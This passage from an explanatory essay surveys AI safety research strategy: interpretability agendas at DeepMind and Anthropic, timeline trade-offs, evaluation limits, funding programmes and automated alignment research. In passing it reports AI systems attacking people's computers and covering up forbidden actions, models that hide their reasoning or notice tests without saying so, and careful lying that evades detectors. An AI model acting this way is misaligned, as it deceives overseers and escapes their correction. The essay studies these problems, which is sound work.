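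DeepMind's team changed direction largely because a method had worked less well than it hoped. Anthropic's team said more about new problems. Companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. AI systems had also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

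Anthropic developed new tools despite a shorter horizon. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in plain words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Subhash Kantamneni had earlier led the work in which autoencoders repeatedly performed worse than simpler methods. Kuhn expected people who know a method's failures in detail to be well placed to look for its successor, and Kantamneni's work is a small example.

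| Change | What was familiar | What was new | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind cuts work on sparse autoencoders | The team's overall goal | Several other lines of research | From exploitation to exploration |
| DeepMind's pragmatic programme | Simple, proven methods | The safety problems they apply to | Exploitation of methods, exploration of problems |
| Researchers return to neurons | The object of study | Better tools and larger models | An older tradition revived |
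| Anthropic's interpretability team changes priorities | Existing tools for looking inside models | Investigations of real incidents, new levels of description | Some of both, over a shorter horizon |

Cammarata describes the study of neurons as "rapid normal science". The phrase fits because he is asking the field to stop inventing new ways to decompose networks and instead study the networks themselves in detail. Someone who joined the field in 2024 could reasonably see his proposal as a radical new bet.

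### Short timelines and doubtful methods

Nanda and colleagues justify their programme partly by the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas) will arrive fairly soon. Arb Research collected company leaders' dates for fully automated AI research, which ranged from mid-2027 to 2035. Exploration is worth less when time is short, so an agenda that needs ten years looks like a poor choice to anyone who expects the earlier dates.

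The opposing argument is that today's methods may not work on the systems that matter most, in which case improving them gains little, however soon the improvements arrive. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

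A small calculation separates these two considerations. Suppose an established agenda yields 1 unit of safety if its methods still work on dangerous systems, which has probability r. A new agenda has a 30% chance of yielding 5 units but takes four years, and there is a probability q that dangerous systems arrive first. The new agenda is the better choice if

1.5(1 − q) > r.

| | Established methods probably carry over (r = 0.9) | They probably don't (r = 0.3) |
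|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems probably arrive later (q = 0.2) | New agenda: 1.2 against 0.9 | New agenda: 1.2 against 0.3 |
| They probably arrive first (q = 0.6) | Established agenda: 0.9 against 0.6 | New agenda: 0.6 against 0.3 |

Two people who agree that time is short can still disagree about what to do, because short timelines settle the question only for someone who also expects current methods to carry over.

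Rapid change in models doesn't clearly favour either established or new agendas. It makes current techniques obsolete, as is happening with reading models' written reasoning, but a new technique that takes four years to develop for today's models could also be obsolete by the time it is finished. Nanda and colleagues think the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models if they arrive soon. For people who expect something very different, they suggest topics that have stayed relevant across many kinds of network. Expecting very different systems would therefore be a reason to do basic research, including some that is decades old, rather than the newest work.

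Most of the people in this dispute are arguing about where the next researcher should go, not the whole field, and the answer depends on how many already work in each area. DeepMind's team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought that too many already did, because they enjoy it. Their critic thought that too few people still aimed at fundamental understanding. The 501st person on iterative alignment probably adds less than each of the first 50 did, but the same is true of the hundredth person to study a fashionable question in interpretability.

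### Feedback about a failure that hasn't happened

Unlike a factory manager, who will see the costs of a bad method, an AI safety team that chooses a bad agenda may see nothing wrong, and perhaps even a good record, until a powerful system causes a disaster.

If a company runs 1,000 tests that are a fair sample of real use and finds no serious misbehaviour, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. That still allows up to about 3,000 incidents in a million uses. If the model can detect that it's being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often could, the result may provide almost no evidence about real use.

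Researchers therefore depend on substitutes. They can build a model with a known flaw and see whether a method finds the flaw, or test whether a method that works on one model still works on a larger one. They can also learn from real but less serious incidents, and by late 2026 Anthropic had enough of these to influence its research priorities. Each substitute favors methods that catch failures people already know how to produce or recognize. For example, Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit they are about to lie, which could get a perfect score on a test but miss every model that lies carefully.

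One proposed check, a useful one, is to ask whether success on a task would make researchers believe they were closer to the final goal. DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders did well on this check because the team had said what it expected and why, so the result could change the team's view. For theoretical work such as agent foundations, it is often hard to name any result in the next two years that would change researchers' views in this way. Organizations that fund only projects with quick tests will drop such work whether or not it is good.

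### Paying people to look elsewhere

Some organizations have tried to widen the range of research approaches. In 2022 Conjecture, a London AI company, ran Refine, a three-month programme for people who wanted to develop unusual approaches to alignment. It ran only once. Three months is enough to write down an idea and find its obvious faults, but rarely enough to become good at a new method, so a programme that short risks the failure trap, in which people drop each new idea too soon.

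Funding calls can pay for longer attempts. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, announced in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in 21 areas, including jailbreaks, deceptive behaviour, interpretability and theory. That July, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. It invited proposals from machine learning and from other fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science.

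A complexity theorist who applies for AI safety funding brings training in another tradition, like many of Kuhn's successful outsiders. But applicants can see from the funder's list of 21 research areas what it already considers promising. Someone whose idea fits none of them may rewrite it until it fits one, which would make it more conventional.

### When AI systems do the safety research

AI systems can now do some safety research, and they are best at the part with clear feedback. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to reduce, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to jailbreaks (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*). An agent worked on one failure at a time, searching the literature, proposing a training method, training a small model for about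 30 minutes and measuring the result on public tests, then trying to improve it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the agents found improvements for all ten failures without making the models less capable.

The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours. That comparison favours the agents, because eight hours isn't long for a person to develop a training method, and the agents' best attempts were compared with people's single attempts. More strikingly, the agents did no better when they started from the humans' ideas.

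Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public tests for them already exist. They left out problems where people can't easily judge success, such as finding out what a model really believes. Automation therefore first reduces the work of refining established agendas. A safety team could use the time saved to work on problems that have no tests, but a manager who goes by visible results will be tempted to give the agents more of the problems they already handle well.

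The choice of agenda is harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals, then tested whether AI models preferred the same ones. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals (about 55), compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Random guessing would do at least as well as the model about 4% of the time.

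Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight open-ended machine learning problems. The models designed the experiments, and a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The estimate for computing power is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's efficiency.

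In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the human research communities on broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches.

*TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* both treat the judgement of existing researchers as the right answer. This standard is reasonable for checking whether a model could help with ordinary planning, and it's hard to think of another when nobody knows which proposals will work, but it is a poor way to find a model that can spot a neglected idea. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which researchers felt confident and tended to agree, and an AI system had written all the proposals. If those researchers share a mistaken belief about which agendas are hopeless, a model that rightly disagreed with them would score lower.
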